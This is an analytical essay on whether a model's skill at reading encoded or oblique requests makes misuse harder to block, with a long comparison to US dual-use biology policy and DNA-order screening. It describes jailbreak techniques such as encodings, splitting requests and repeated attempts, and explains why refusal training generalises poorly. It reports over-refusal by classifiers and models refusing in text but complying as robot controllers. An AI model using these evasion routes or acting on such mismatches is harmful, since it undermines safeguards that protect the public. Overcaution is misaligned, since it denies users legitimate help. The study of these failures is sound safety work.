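# Does a language model's skill at reading disguised requests make misuse harder to block?

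## The question, and how deployed models are protected

A large language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to answer questions and carry out tasks in ordinary language. The companies that build these models try to stop them from helping with things such as malicious software and biological weapons, and some users disguise their requests to get that help anyway. A model too weak to understand a disguised request cannot answer it, but one that understands it may either help or recognise the harm and decline. So, before looking at any evidence, it is unclear whether a model becomes easier or harder to misuse as its interpretive capability (its ability to recover meaning that a text does not state plainly) improves. Life scientists face a similar problem with research that can be used for both medicine and weapons.

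Maddula (2026), in *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs*, measured this dilemma in five small models. Maddula wrote 300 harmful requests in plain text and in six altered forms, then sorted the 10,500 replies into harmful answers, safe responses, comprehension failures and replies too garbled to classify. A comprehension failure meant that the model gave no harmful help because it did not understand the request. The models gave harmful help in 22.87% of replies to plain-text requests but in only two of 1,500 replies (0.13%) to encoded ones, and 65.6% of the replies to encoded requests were comprehension failures. In the 343 cases where a model answered the plain version harmfully, the encoded version led to comprehension failure 299 times and a safe response 34 times. Models often said they had decoded a request successfully and then answered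 a different question, as when one responded to a request about attacking a database with a recipe for tomato sauce.

Judged only by their harmful answers, these models would seem safer when requests were disguised. Google's Gemma 2 9B seems more likely to have understood the encoded requests and declined them, since it gave safe responses to 83% of them, but Maddula counted curt refusals as safe, and a curt refusal does not prove that the model understood the request. Mistral 7B produced 85% of the harmful answers, so the total mostly reflects one model. The automated judge reported comprehension failure more readily than the human checker did, so the 65.6% failure rate may be too high. All five models are also small, with 3 to 9 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and the results may not extend to leading models.

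### Encoded and oblique requests

Obfuscation means disguising a request's meaning or purpose, and it covers two different practices. In an encoded request, someone has transformed the letters or symbols, so the reader must decode them before understanding the request. For example, a user might ask how much food a "3-1-20" needs each day, with numbers standing for letters of the alphabet. A reader who doesn't work out that "3-1-20" means "cat" can't answer the question.

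An oblique request uses ordinary language but hides its purpose, either through euphemism or technical framing or by splitting the request into harmless-looking parts. For example, someone planning a surprise marriage proposal might ask how to estimate a ring size from a glove, and a day later ask which restaurants have quiet corner tables, without ever mentioning the proposal.

A model that can't understand an encoded request can't give the harmful answer. Failing to understand an oblique request offers no such protection, because a model can answer every part correctly without recognizing what the parts are for. Only a model that infers the purpose has a reason to decline, and even a model that reads requests perfectly may not be able to tell whether the purpose is harmful. For example, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, says that legitimate penetration testing, in which a company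 hires people to break into its own computers, differs from the harmful kind in who is doing the work and under what authorization. A model usually has only the user's word for that. In tests of Mythos 5.1, one of its stronger models, Anthropic found that it accepted unverifiable claims of authorization somewhat more readily than Opus 5, another Claude model.

### Layers of protection

Without special measures, a model will generally try to answer any request it receives. *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (Rescorla, 2026) describes two main techniques for preventing this: training the model to decline, and filtering its inputs and outputs.

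Refusal training follows the main training run. The developer shows the model example conversations, or has people or other AI systems grade its replies, and adjusts the parameters until the model is likely to decline harmful requests. The same network does both the reading and the refusing. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt identified a weakness in 2023 that they named mismatched generalization. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) summarise the idea in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, writing that safety training generalises worse than capability does, so a model may understand a request that looks unlike anything its refusal training covered.

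A classifier is a separate system, usually a smaller AI model, that screens a model's inputs, outputs or internal activity and can block an exchange. CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a think-tank briefing, says that adding classifiers means a harmful request has to get past several machine learning systems instead of one. The difficulty is deciding which requests to block. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers against cyberattacks. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately set them to block some requests that were probably harmless, so that a request had to look clearly safe to get through. When a classifier blocks a request, the user gets a notice and an answer from a less capable model.

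This "safety margin" leads to over-refusal, the refusing or blocking of legitimate requests. Anthropic has since been narrowing the margin. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a change in August that cut the number of biology questions going to a weaker model by about 85%. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported about 55% fewer blocks in early tests of Fable 5.2, which followed in November, than in the previous version. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. Reductions that large suggest the earlier settings caught a lot of ordinary work.

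Other protections work after the model has answered. Anthropic has described searching offline for jailbreaks and attempted jailbreaks with classifiers more powerful than its real-time ones. This kind of account monitoring can detect patterns across many exchanges that no single exchange would reveal. It should therefore help against requests that a user has split into parts, although it can't retract answers the user already has.

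Developers also control who gets which safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two products are the same underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organizations with beneficial uses in those fields can apply for Mythos. Both can decode the same text, but a malicious user could get much more out of Mythos. The risk of misuse therefore depends on the whole deployed system, and a study that tests a model without its safeguards measures only part of that risk.

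Most of these protections can be removed from an open-weight model, whose parameters are public so that users can run and alter it themselves. A user can leave out the filters. Refusal training stays in the parameters, but Rescorla notes that it is fairly easy to reverse in current models, with little loss of performance, and that uncensored versions of popular models already circulate widely.

### Jailbreaks and attack success rates

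A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its developer has tried to prevent. Developers worry most about universal jailbreaks, which work across many different prohibited requests, but many jailbreaks are much narrower. In June 2026 researchers at Amazon got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its classifiers and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The US government imposed export controls, and Anthropic withdrew the model for more than two weeks. But every other model Anthropic tested, including several much weaker ones, could produce the same exploit demonstration, so by Anthropic's account the jailbreak gave attackers no new capability. Anthropic has since drafted a severity scale that puts any jailbreak with no capability gain in the lowest band, however easily it works.

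Most research counts successful attacks without weighing them in this way. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests in a test that draw a harmful answer. A tester alters each request, sends it to the model and has a judge decide whether the reply counts as harmful. The judge may be a person, another language model or a simple search for phrases. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the attack success rate is only an estimate of the probability that attacks of a given kind succeed under given conditions. Two rates are comparable if they estimate the same sort of probability and both do so accurately. Published comparisons often fail to meet at least one of these conditions.

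The choice of judge can by itself reverse a finding about whether an attack works. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tried eight attacks on three open-weight models. One attack succeeded in 144 of 150 cases (96.0%) when the judge only checked that the reply contained no stock phrases of refusal. It succeeded in 4 of 150 (2.7%) when a language model graded how specific and convincing the reply was. On one model, most of the reviewed replies merely restated the request. *JailMeter* (2026) proposes a stricter definition, which counts an attack as successful only if the model correctly understands the malicious intent and gives a complete answer. By that standard, the language-model judge from the well-known benchmark HarmBench was wrong about nearly half of the replies it marked as successes.

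The number of attempts matters as well. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $K$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^K.$$

If the success rate per attempt, $p$, is 1%, the chance of at least one success in 90 attempts is about 60%, even though the attack itself has not improved. Nguyen and colleagues also sent 50 undisguised harmful requests to Llama 2, an older open-weight model, 100 times each. Their stricter judge scored half of the requests as successes, which suggests that a model that refuses a request once may comply on another attempt.

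Low rates of compliance with harmful requests can also mislead, because a model may refuse harmless requests just as often. Zhang and colleagues gave four models 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on matching themes, first in plain text and then in encoded form. In plain text, Llama 3.1 8B refused 92% of the harmful requests and 10% of the harmless ones. In encoded form, it refused 99% of both, which would earn an excellent score on a benchmark containing only harmful requests. Qwen2.5 7B refused slightly fewer of the encoded harmful requests, 91%, but only 30% of the harmless ones, so its refusals were still related to whether a request was harmful.

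### What "stronger" means

Studies of whether stronger models are more exposed to misuse often conflate model size, general capability and interpretive capability. Model size is the number of parameters. General capability is performance across many kinds of task, which composite scores such as the Epoch Capabilities Index are meant to measure. Rescorla observes that more capable models generally, but not always, have more parameters. Interpretive capability, the skill of reading disguised requests, is narrower than general capability and can vary from one disguise to the next.

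A model's size is a particularly poor guide to how well it reads disguised requests. Zhang and colleagues tested decoding separately from refusal. On one encoding, three of their models scored 1.00 and Mistral 7B scored 0.00, although all four have 7 to 8 billion parameters. Mistral refused every request in that encoding, including harmless ones, because it could read none of them. In Maddula's data, Mistral 7B misunderstood 40% of all requests, compared with 28% for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters and 17% for a Gemma model with 4 billion. Part of that difference may come from labelling, since a model that refuses curtly never counts as having misunderstood.

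### Three readings of "inherently harder to block"

The claim that skill at reading makes misuse inherently harder to block could mean any of three things, and they call for different evidence.

On the precondition reading, the claim is only that a model must be able to read a disguised request before it can be misused through one. This is almost true by definition for encoded requests, and the tomato sauce recipe illustrates it fairly well. For oblique requests it is true only in a weak sense, because the model has to understand the words but not their purpose. The claim also doesn't imply that models that read better will help more often, since the ability that lets a model answer also lets it recognise harm.

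On the trend reading, exposure to misuse rises with capability across the models that people actually build. This could be true of one generation of models and false of the next, because the developers with the most capable models may also invest the most in safeguards. A proper test would use the same requests, judge and number of attempts for every model, and would separately measure how well each model decodes disguised requests. It would also consider how useful the answers are, since a strong model's harmful answer may help an attacker far more than a weak model's.

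Taken strictly, "inherently" means that no safeguard can offset the rise. This impossibility reading is easy to confuse with the much weaker claim that no safeguard is perfect, which hardly anyone disputes. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully robust to jailbreaks, and CNAS considers every model vulnerable in principle but maintains that developers can strengthen their defences in practice. CNAS reports mixed results for 2026. By January, experts had attacked one of Anthropic's defences for more than 1,700 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. In April, the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, found one for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in only six hours. A successful attack on one system does not establish the impossibility reading, which would require evidence that exposure keeps rising however much developers improve refusal training, classifiers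 and monitoring. The reading is easier to defend for open-weight models, because their users can remove all three.

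## What dual-use biology shows about controlling hazardous knowledge

Biologists have argued since the early 2000s about research that could help both doctors and attackers. The most worrying kind is called dual-use research of concern (DURC), which is legitimate life-science research whose results someone could directly misapply to cause serious harm. To control it, someone has to work out what a text would let its readers do, and the wording often doesn't settle that. Disguised requests pose a similar problem, and scientists and officials have left a long record of trying to solve it in biology.

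### Four experiments

In 2001 Ronald Jackson, Ian Ramshaw and colleagues in Australia published an experiment on mousepox, a virus that does not infect people. They wanted to control mouse plagues with a virus that made mice infertile, but their altered virus killed mice that should have resisted it, including some that had been vaccinated. Because mousepox is related to smallpox, critics asked whether the paper might help someone defeat the smallpox vaccine. A reviewer reading the original proposal would have seen a pest-control project.

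A year later Jeronimo Cello, Aniko Paul and Eckard Wimmer, at Stony Brook in New York, reported that they had built infectious poliovirus from its published genetic sequence and mail-order DNA. The sequence had been public for about two decades, but now it could be used to make the virus, so governments could no longer control access to a virus just by controlling the samples.

In the third paper, published in 2005, Terrence Tumpey and colleagues described how they reconstructed the influenza virus that killed tens of millions of people in 1918 and 1919. Grinbaum and Adomaitis (2023), in *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models*, date the current phase of the dual-use debate from this paper. They point out that Tumpey's team had mentioned historical curiosity as a motive, then added a late note saying that the fundamental purpose was to protect public health. A new US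 advisory panel, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), read the manuscript before publication and supported it.

The board found the next case much harder. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, submitted papers on altered H5N1 bird flu viruses that could spread through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for people in influenza research. Natural H5N1 had killed more than half of people with confirmed infections but rarely spread between people. In December 2011 the NSABB advised the two journals, *Science* and *Nature*, to publish the conclusions but leave out the details that would let others repeat the work. Influenza researchers announced a voluntary pause in such experiments the following month.

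In March 2012 the board looked at revised manuscripts and reversed itself. It backed full publication of Kawaoka's paper unanimously and of Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. Fouchier's revised paper made clearer that the ferrets infected through the air had not died; many people had feared otherwise after the first version. Board members also heard that the details might help health officials watch for dangerous changes in wild viruses. Nobody had found a practical way to share the withheld details only with the officials who needed them. Both papers were in print by the end of June.

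This history suggests that even competent readers can't always judge how hazardous a text is just by reading it. Largely the same experts reviewed largely the same experiments twice, about four months apart, and gave opposite advice the second time because they had changed their view of what the details would enable and for whom. Redaction also required a way to get the withheld details to legitimate users, and in 2012 there wasn't one.

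### The rules that followed

The US rules go back to a 2004 report from the National Research Council, *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*. Most people call it the Fink report, after the geneticist Gerald Fink, who chaired the committee. The mousepox and poliovirus papers were among the cases the committee discussed. It recommended expert review for seven "experiments of concern", meaning experiments that would:

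- show how to make a vaccine ineffective;
- make a pathogen resistant to useful antibiotics or antiviral drugs;
- make a pathogen more virulent, or a harmless microbe virulent;
- make a pathogen spread more easily;
- change which species a pathogen can infect;
- help a pathogen escape diagnosis or detection;
- help someone turn a biological agent or toxin into a weapon.

Every item describes an effect rather than a specific organism. The committee wanted scientists and journals to do most of the policing themselves, and its proposal for an advisory board led to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB).

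In 2007 the NSABB proposed a definition that later policies adapted. It covered research that, on current understanding, could reasonably be expected to provide knowledge, products or technologies that others could directly misapply to threaten public health, agriculture, plants, animals, the environment or materiel. Without the word "directly", the definition would cover most of microbiology, because almost any advance in the field might eventually contribute to a weapon. The board also drew up seven categories similar to the Fink committee's.

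The government's first DURC policy, issued in March 2012, added a list of 15 agents and toxins. Officials reviewed a federally funded project only if it used one of them and also fell into one of seven categories of experiment. Requiring both conditions kept the workload manageable, but it would have excluded two of the four experiments that had started the argument, because mousepox and poliovirus weren't on the list. A companion policy in 2014 made universities and other research institutions responsible for identifying projects that met both conditions.

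Later in 2014 the White House paused funding for some gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new or stronger abilities. The pause covered certain work on influenza and two coronaviruses and lasted until 2017, when the health department had a framework for reviewing proposals. In 2024 the government merged its earlier policies into one with a longer list of agents. *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* (Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2025) describes the merged policy's two categories. Category 1 covered nine outcomes of dual-use research, and Category 2 covered four outcomes involving pathogens with pandemic potential. Category 2 had priority and applied to experiments that could enhance a pathogen's pandemic potential, regardless of the starting pathogen.

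That policy was due to take effect on May 6, 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order that suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and told officials to revise or replace the 2024 policy within 120 days. Hosseini, Eisenman and colleagues (2026) report in *Guidelines needed for the use of AI in the preparation or review* that the order defined such research as work that makes an infectious agent or toxin more pathogenic or more transmissible and could have significant consequences for society.

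The United States Government (2026) took more than fourteen months to issue the replacement, its Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research, which came out on July 20, 2026 and supersedes the policies of 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024. It prohibits federal funding for work with a biological agent if the work seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes and could have significant negative consequences for society. If a project only has the potential to reach one of those outcomes, a new independent body must review it to check that it isn't prohibited. The policy also prohibits funding for research in countries of concern, or with foreign institutions and individuals of concern.

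The new policy drops the list of organisms but keeps a list of outcomes. Officials present this as a move from a list-based approach to a risk-based one, and Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, likewise contrasts the policy with earlier frameworks built around a limited list of regulated pathogens. The seven outcomes closely follow the NSABB's 2007 categories, in places word for word. However, the 2007 category on disrupting immunity excluded work with a clinical or agricultural justification. The new list itself has no such exception, although a footnote calls for weighing the benefit to medical countermeasures against the harm.

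Only some of the new system's deadlines have passed. Funding agencies had until October 18 to set up the review body and until November 17 to issue guidance to research institutions. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* gave mid-November as the planned date for implementation. Institutions have until January 16, 2027 to set up their own review committees, and federal departments have the same deadline for their detailed rules. The 2025 suspension continues until those rules and the review mechanisms are in place.

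### Too wide and too narrow

A list of named pathogens is too narrow because the hazard can appear in one that isn't listed, as it did with mousepox. It is also too broad, because most work on listed pathogens is for purposes such as developing vaccines and diagnostic tests. Pannu and colleagues quote an earlier verdict that pathogen lists are "both too specific and too ambiguous" for many of their uses. They also cite a 2006 National Academies panel, chaired by Stanley Lemon and David Relman, which wanted biosecurity measures to focus on the properties that make an agent dangerous and on how new technology might alter them. This argument is stronger now that researchers increasingly move parts of one organism into another, because a trait can then appear under a different name.

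Word filters for language models have the same two faults. A filter that blocks the word "anthrax" stops a farmer from asking about vaccinating cattle and lets through anyone who avoids the word.

One advantage of lists is that researchers can easily tell whether a list applies to them. Pannu and colleagues still consider lists useful for controlling access to whole organisms, for example through export controls. Lists suit this purpose because a known virus can be identified by name. But Pannu and colleagues object that lists can't keep up with new technology and may make people feel safer than they are.

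Rules about effects require judgement, and the reaction to the 2026 policy suggests how hard that judgement is to write down. ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a summary from the federal preparedness agency, calls the policy "a single, clear standard". SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reported that even some scientists who favour tighter regulation feared the policy's vague wording would complicate the rules. ASM, the main American society of microbiologists, objected in a statement quoted by CIDRAP that the policy defines several categories broadly and that shutting down the research in them would impede the response to future outbreaks.

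The dispute is partly about how likely a dangerous outcome has to be. Under the policy, a project has the potential for such an outcome if relevant experts would expect it with "a non-trivial likelihood", which excludes outcomes that are technically possible but highly unlikely. Two careful experts could easily disagree about whether an experiment meets that standard. Grinbaum and Adomaitis make a similar complaint about the older guidance, which asked scientists to consider scenarios that were "highly unlikely but still credible". They think such wording suits lawyers and regulators better than working biologists, and helps explain why the NSABB's recommendations had little lasting effect on science.

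So dropping the list removes one kind of error but makes reviewers' job harder. They need to understand what an experiment would do and agree on it often enough that researchers can predict how their work will be judged.

### DNA orders as a test of disguise

The screening of DNA orders is one of the few parts of this debate that have produced measurements. Laboratories routinely buy made-to-order DNA from commercial suppliers. Many suppliers use software to compare each order with known sequences from dangerous organisms and toxins, and they hold back close matches for a person to examine. The software mainly measures how similar two strings of letters are, so it is a sophisticated version of checking names against a list.

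Sequence similarity is an imperfect guide to function. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and what it does depends largely on the shape the chain folds into. Quite different chains can fold into similar shapes, much as two sentences can share a meaning but hardly any words. AI protein-design tools, which researchers use to find better medicines and enzymes, can propose many such alternatives.

In a 2025 study in *Science*, Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues, a group led from Microsoft, used AI tools to produce more than 70,000 reformulated versions of 72 proteins of concern. They ran these through four screening programs, which couldn't detect them reliably. The researchers then worked with the software's makers on patches, after which the programs caught on average about 97% of the versions most likely to work like the originals. Nobody made the proteins, so nobody knows how many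 of the missed ones would have been harmful. The remaining 3% were only predicted to work like the originals.

The group also left the sensitive data out of its paper and gave them to an independent biosecurity organisation, which decides which researchers may see them. The plan to redact the H5N1 papers failed in 2012 partly because there was no system like this for sharing the withheld details.

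In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Horvitz (2026) gave the four patched programs a harder test by presenting the reformulated sequences in short fragments. Two programs robustly detected fragments as short as 50 nucleotides (the letters of DNA) without further changes, which is better than the US screening framework's standard. Upgraded versions of the other two also improved. Horvitz regards the result as confirmation that the tools work, but also thinks the field urgently needs methods that don't rely on comparing sequences.

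Both conclusions seem right. The 2025 failure looked alarming, but within a year or so better software had restored most of the lost ability to detect disguised designs, so better disguising tools don't automatically defeat screening. However, a database helps less the further a harmful design is from everything already known. A detection rate also doesn't show how many harmless orders a tool would hold up, which matters to a supplier just as over-refusal matters to an AI company.

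Predicting function directly would solve part of this, but it is difficult. *Without safeguards, AI-Biology integration risks accelerating future pandemics* (Wang, Huot and colleagues, 2026) calls this an evaluation bottleneck, because someone usually has to make a new protein to be sure what it does, and making it is dangerous if it turns out to be harmful. The paper contrasts this with text from a language model, which people can read and judge directly. Chatbot developers have an easier task than DNA suppliers in this respect.

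Good software also can't stop orders that never go through it. Wang and colleagues cite an exercise at MIT in which most suppliers filled disguised orders that screening should have stopped. A new national screening policy closes some of this gap by setting a condition on federal funding. According to Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a bulletin on regulatory changes, by July 13, 2027, recipients of federal funds must buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from suppliers that adhere to the policy. The same rule applies to benchtop synthesis machines from October 11, 2027. The condition doesn't apply to buyers without federal funds.

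### Extending DURC to AI

Grinbaum and Adomaitis propose treating research on large language models as dual-use research of concern (DURC). They look for a counterpart to each of the seven DURC categories from the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB). They match agents that are more stable or spread more easily with, among other things, a model's ability to rewrite code or language to hide malicious intent. They match a wider range of hosts with a wider range of people who can afford to misuse the technology, and a more susceptible host population with society's growing reliance on text written by AI.

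The first of these is a useful reminder that models can write disguises as well as read them. The others are looser. A laboratory can measure which species a virus infects, whereas "more people can afford it" is true of nearly every successful technology. Grinbaum and Adomaitis warn against defining dual use so broadly that it includes kitchen knives, yet they conclude that research on powerful generative AI, including language models, should count as DURC. The biological categories were meant to pick out a few experiments from a large and mostly harmless field, and a version that covers the whole field can't do that.

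They don't want a ban, and they think much of the label's value is political and symbolic. Their practical recommendations include standard tests for deliberate abuse, probing by independent testers, and rules for sharing responsibility among developers, deployers and users. These are sensible, but none of them requires any reference to viruses.

Pannu and colleagues try to apply the 2024 policy more narrowly, to biological AI models, which learn from data such as genetic and protein sequences. For each of the policy's thirteen outcomes, they give examples of AI capabilities that could help someone reach it, and they recommend that developers test for those capabilities before release. They say the tests should focus on what a model can do, whichever pathogen is involved, and should start with outcomes that could lead to pandemics. They also recommend that developers decide in advance which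 results would be unacceptable and how they would respond. When the paper appeared in May 2025, researchers had fully realised and validated only one of the listed capabilities.

This version is as selective as the original, and it puts the questions to the model before anyone has asked it for help. It also has an old problem, because a good test of dangerous biological knowledge may itself contain some of that knowledge. A few companies have kept their tests private for that reason. Pannu and colleagues suggest that developers could share the tests with each other and with governments through secure channels. For cases where checking a design would mean making it, they point to a US government request for "peaceful proxy" tests, which measure the same ability on something harmless.

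US policy has so far been more cautious than either proposal. In January 2026 Wang and colleagues criticised the DURC rules for relying on static lists that miss what AI models of proteins can do. The July policy drops the list of organisms but mostly does not restrict computational work. Researchers may use federal money to develop biological software, and may use that software to design new agents, unless a foreign entity of concern is involved. The prohibition applies once a proposal includes plans to create a prohibited agent. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reported that the White House would set up an interagency group to monitor AI in biology instead of barring funds for it.

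There is a reasonable case for relying on checks after the design stage. A design on a computer can't infect anyone, and turning it into an organism involves laboratories and DNA suppliers, where people can still intervene. The weakness is that preventing misuse then depends entirely on those later checks.

### Where the analogy fails

The most obvious difference is volume. The NSABB spent months reviewing two papers, and it had the complete manuscripts and could question their authors. The review body under the 2026 policy should reach its recommendation within 90 days, or 30 in urgent cases. A popular language model answers millions of private requests, and its safeguards have to screen each one almost immediately, usually from the conversation alone.

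At that scale, even a small error rate produces many errors. Suppose that one request in 100,000 is malicious, and that a filter catches 99% of those while wrongly blocking 1% of the rest. Out of ten million requests, it would block 99 of the 100 malicious ones and about 100,000 harmless ones. Only about one blocked request in a thousand would be malicious. These figures are invented, but any filter screening for something very rare has this problem, and no panel of experts could review that many blocked requests by hand.

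Reviewers in biology also know who is applying. A scientist seeking a grant gives a name, an institution and a list of key collaborators, and must state in writing whether the project falls under the policy. Applicants who make false statements can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. A chatbot user may give only an email address and a story that can't be verified. Threatening to withhold federal funding wouldn't work on chatbot developers either. Grinbaum and Adomaitis note that DURC relies on conditions attached to public money, while private companies pay for most generative AI, and that a rule in one country doesn't bind developers in another. Biology has a milder form of this funding gap, since the 2026 policy only encourages institutions without federal funds to follow equivalent procedures.

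Some kinds of misuse involve no step comparable to ordering DNA. An attacker who wants a pathogen must still obtain materials and make it, which gives other people a chance to notice. Someone who wants malicious software may be able to run the model's answer straight away, so the safeguards around the model matter more for cyberattacks than they do in biology.

Nobody can recall a published paper, so the NSABB had to get its judgment right before publication. The developer of a hosted AI model is better placed in this respect, because it can change the model's safeguards after a mistake, close an account, or look for suspicious patterns across many conversations. Releasing an open-weight model is much closer to publishing a paper, because copies remain in circulation whatever the developer later decides.

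For disguised requests, the most important difference from biosecurity review is that a language model both screens the request and answers it. The experts who review a manuscript aren't the people who might misuse it, so a board that understands virology better can review better without helping an attacker. A model that is better at reading disguised requests can use that skill to refuse them or to give the harmful answer.

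## Reading, refusing and answering well: the three steps behind a harmful answer

An attacker gets useful help from a disguised request only if the model works out what the request means, goes ahead instead of refusing, and gives an answer good enough to use. Let $d$ be the chance that the model decodes the request, $r$ the chance that it refuses once it has decoded it, and $q$ the usefulness of any answer it gives, from 0 (worthless) to 1 (everything the attacker wanted). The model's exposure to misuse, $E$, is then

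$$E = d(1-r)q.$$

$E$ is how useful one reply is to the attacker, on average. Because $r$ covers only requests the model has decoded, refusing a request it couldn't read reflects a low $d$, not a high $r$. The formula simplifies by treating decoding as all or nothing, ignoring harmless requests that the model wrongly refuses, and leaving out external classifiers, which would add another factor.

More capable models tend to decode more requests and give better answers, so $d$ and $q$ both raise exposure. Whether a stronger model is more exposed therefore depends on $r$. The numbers in this table are illustrative and don't come from any real model.

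| Model | $d$ | $r$ | $q$ | $E$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.3 | 0.012 |
| Middling | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.6 | 0.336 |
| Strong, refusing no more often | 0.99 | 0.30 | 0.9 | 0.624 |
| Strong, refusing far more often | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.9 | 0.027 |

The middling model is 28 times as exposed as the weak one, even though it refuses slightly more often. The strong model is either nearly twice as exposed as the middling one or less than a tenth as exposed, depending on $r$. The two are equal when

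$$0.99 \times (1-r) \times 0.9 = 0.336,$$

which gives $r \approx 0.62$. Matching the weak model is much harder, because the strong model would have to refuse almost 99% of the harmful requests it decodes. So it matters a lot whether a developer promises that a new model is no worse than the last one or no worse than a model that couldn't read the requests at all.

Refusal training also matters more as models improve. An extra percentage point of refusal lowers exposure by about 0.009 in the strong model but only 0.00015 in the weak one. A developer could neglect refusal training in a model that is bad at reading disguised requests and see almost no harm until a later model reads them well.

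These figures are for a single attempt. Even with $r$ at 0.97, an attacker who made 20 independent attempts on the strong model would have a 45% chance of getting at least one answer.

### Why refusal may lag behind reading

If refusal improved automatically along with reading, the strong model would usually end up in the last row of the table. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) gave a reason why refusal may not keep up, which they called mismatched generalization. A model learns abilities such as reading an unusual encoding from a huge and varied body of text, and its much narrower refusal training may never cover them.

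Wei and colleagues tested GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, on 32 harmful requests. It refused 94% of them in plain text. In one encoding, it misunderstood almost none of them and refused 66% to 88%, depending on the test setup. Its tendency to refuse therefore carried over only partly to the encoded text.

They also argued that scale alone won't fix the problem. A larger model trained on more data gains more abilities, but its refusals won't necessarily extend to all of them. Refusal training has to work in each new format the model learns to read. GPT-4, for instance, could follow some encoded instructions that GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly couldn't. A second weakness, which they called competing objectives, comes from training a model both to follow instructions and to be safe. A larger model still has to trade one off against the other.

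Wei and colleagues said that scale may make the mismatch worse if developers don't extend safety training to match, but they didn't rule out that developers could do so. Their evidence for the mechanism was also only indirect, because they couldn't inspect how OpenAI and Anthropic had trained their models.

Three years later, leading models still show a mismatch of this kind, at least between chat and physical action. In *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026) tested seven models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on the same hazardous tasks in text and as robot controllers. The models refused 73% of the tasks in text but only 18% to 25% when controlling a simulated robot. GPT-5.6 Sol refused every text request but none of its trials on a physical robot.

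The robot transcripts show failures at different steps. Often a model didn't recognise an object and so missed the danger. In other cases it identified the object but didn't work out the consequences. In 174 runs, a model agreed to put a can of compressed air on a burner. None of those transcripts mentions pressure, explosion or flammability, though the same models raised these hazards in text.

The clearest failure of refusal itself involved an instruction to stab whatever wasn't the bread, when the other object was a baby doll. Given a list of the objects, GPT-5.6 Sol refused in every text sample but attempted the stabbing in every simulated trial. It had the same information both times, so the change looks like a drop in $r$. Stabbing a doll hurts nobody, Sun and colleagues used only five tasks with one wording each, and controlling a robot differs from decoding a disguised request. Still,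 the result makes it hard to assume that refusals learned in chat will carry over everywhere a model's abilities do.

The mismatch may not be limited to refusal either. *LLM Alignment–Utility Asymmetry under Semantic-Preserving Transformations* (2026) reports that models given transformed text also became more likely to give in to user pressure and rely on stereotypes, though they kept much of their ability to read it. If so, developers would have to check each kind of trained behaviour in each format.

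More of the usual training helped Tülu 3, an open-weight model, distinguish harmful from harmless encoded requests by about as much as it helped in plain text. Zhang and colleagues compared three successive versions of the model, using checkpoints its developers had published. They measured the "harm gap", which is the refusal rate for harmful requests minus the rate for matching harmless ones. Between the first and last versions, it rose from 0.55 to 0.80 in plain text and from 0.20 to 0.46 in encoded text. The harm gap for encoded text therefore remained about 0.35 lower than for plain text.

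This result suggests that refusal training has some effect on encoded text, but that even a lot of ordinary training may not close the gap. It comes from one family of models with 8 billion parameters, so larger models may behave differently.

### How incomprehension passes for safety

A test that counts only harmful answers can rate a model that rarely understands disguised requests as being as safe as one that usually refuses them. The weak model in the table decodes 5% of requests and answers 80% of those, so it gives harmful answers to 4%. A strong model that decodes 99% and refuses 96% of those would also give harmful answers to about 4%. If both learned to decode every request and kept refusing at the same rates, the weak model's rate would rise to 80%, while the strong model's would stay at about 4%.

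Counting refusals as well doesn't fully solve this. A tester who records every reply as either a refusal or compliance will usually count an irrelevant answer as a refusal, because it contains nothing harmful. An explicit refusal is also ambiguous, since the model may have recognised the harm or only reacted to how the text looked.

Maddula's Quad-State study, published in October 2026, treats failure to understand a request as a separate category of response. It covers Gemma 2 9B, Mistral 7B, Gemma 3 4B, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B. The requests fall into six areas, including computer intrusion, disinformation and harassment. Of the 10,500 replies, 67% were safe, 21% were comprehension failures, 12% gave harmful help and less than 1% were too garbled to classify.

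The pattern is clearer when the six altered forms are grouped by how often the models misread them.

| Form of the request | Harmful help | Comprehension failure |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 22.87% | 0.27% |
| Two forms that models almost always read | 17.20% and 20.27% | 0.67% and 0.13% |
| One form that models sometimes misread | 16.87% | 6.33% |
| Two forms that models often misread | 2.40% each | 34.47% and 36.47% |
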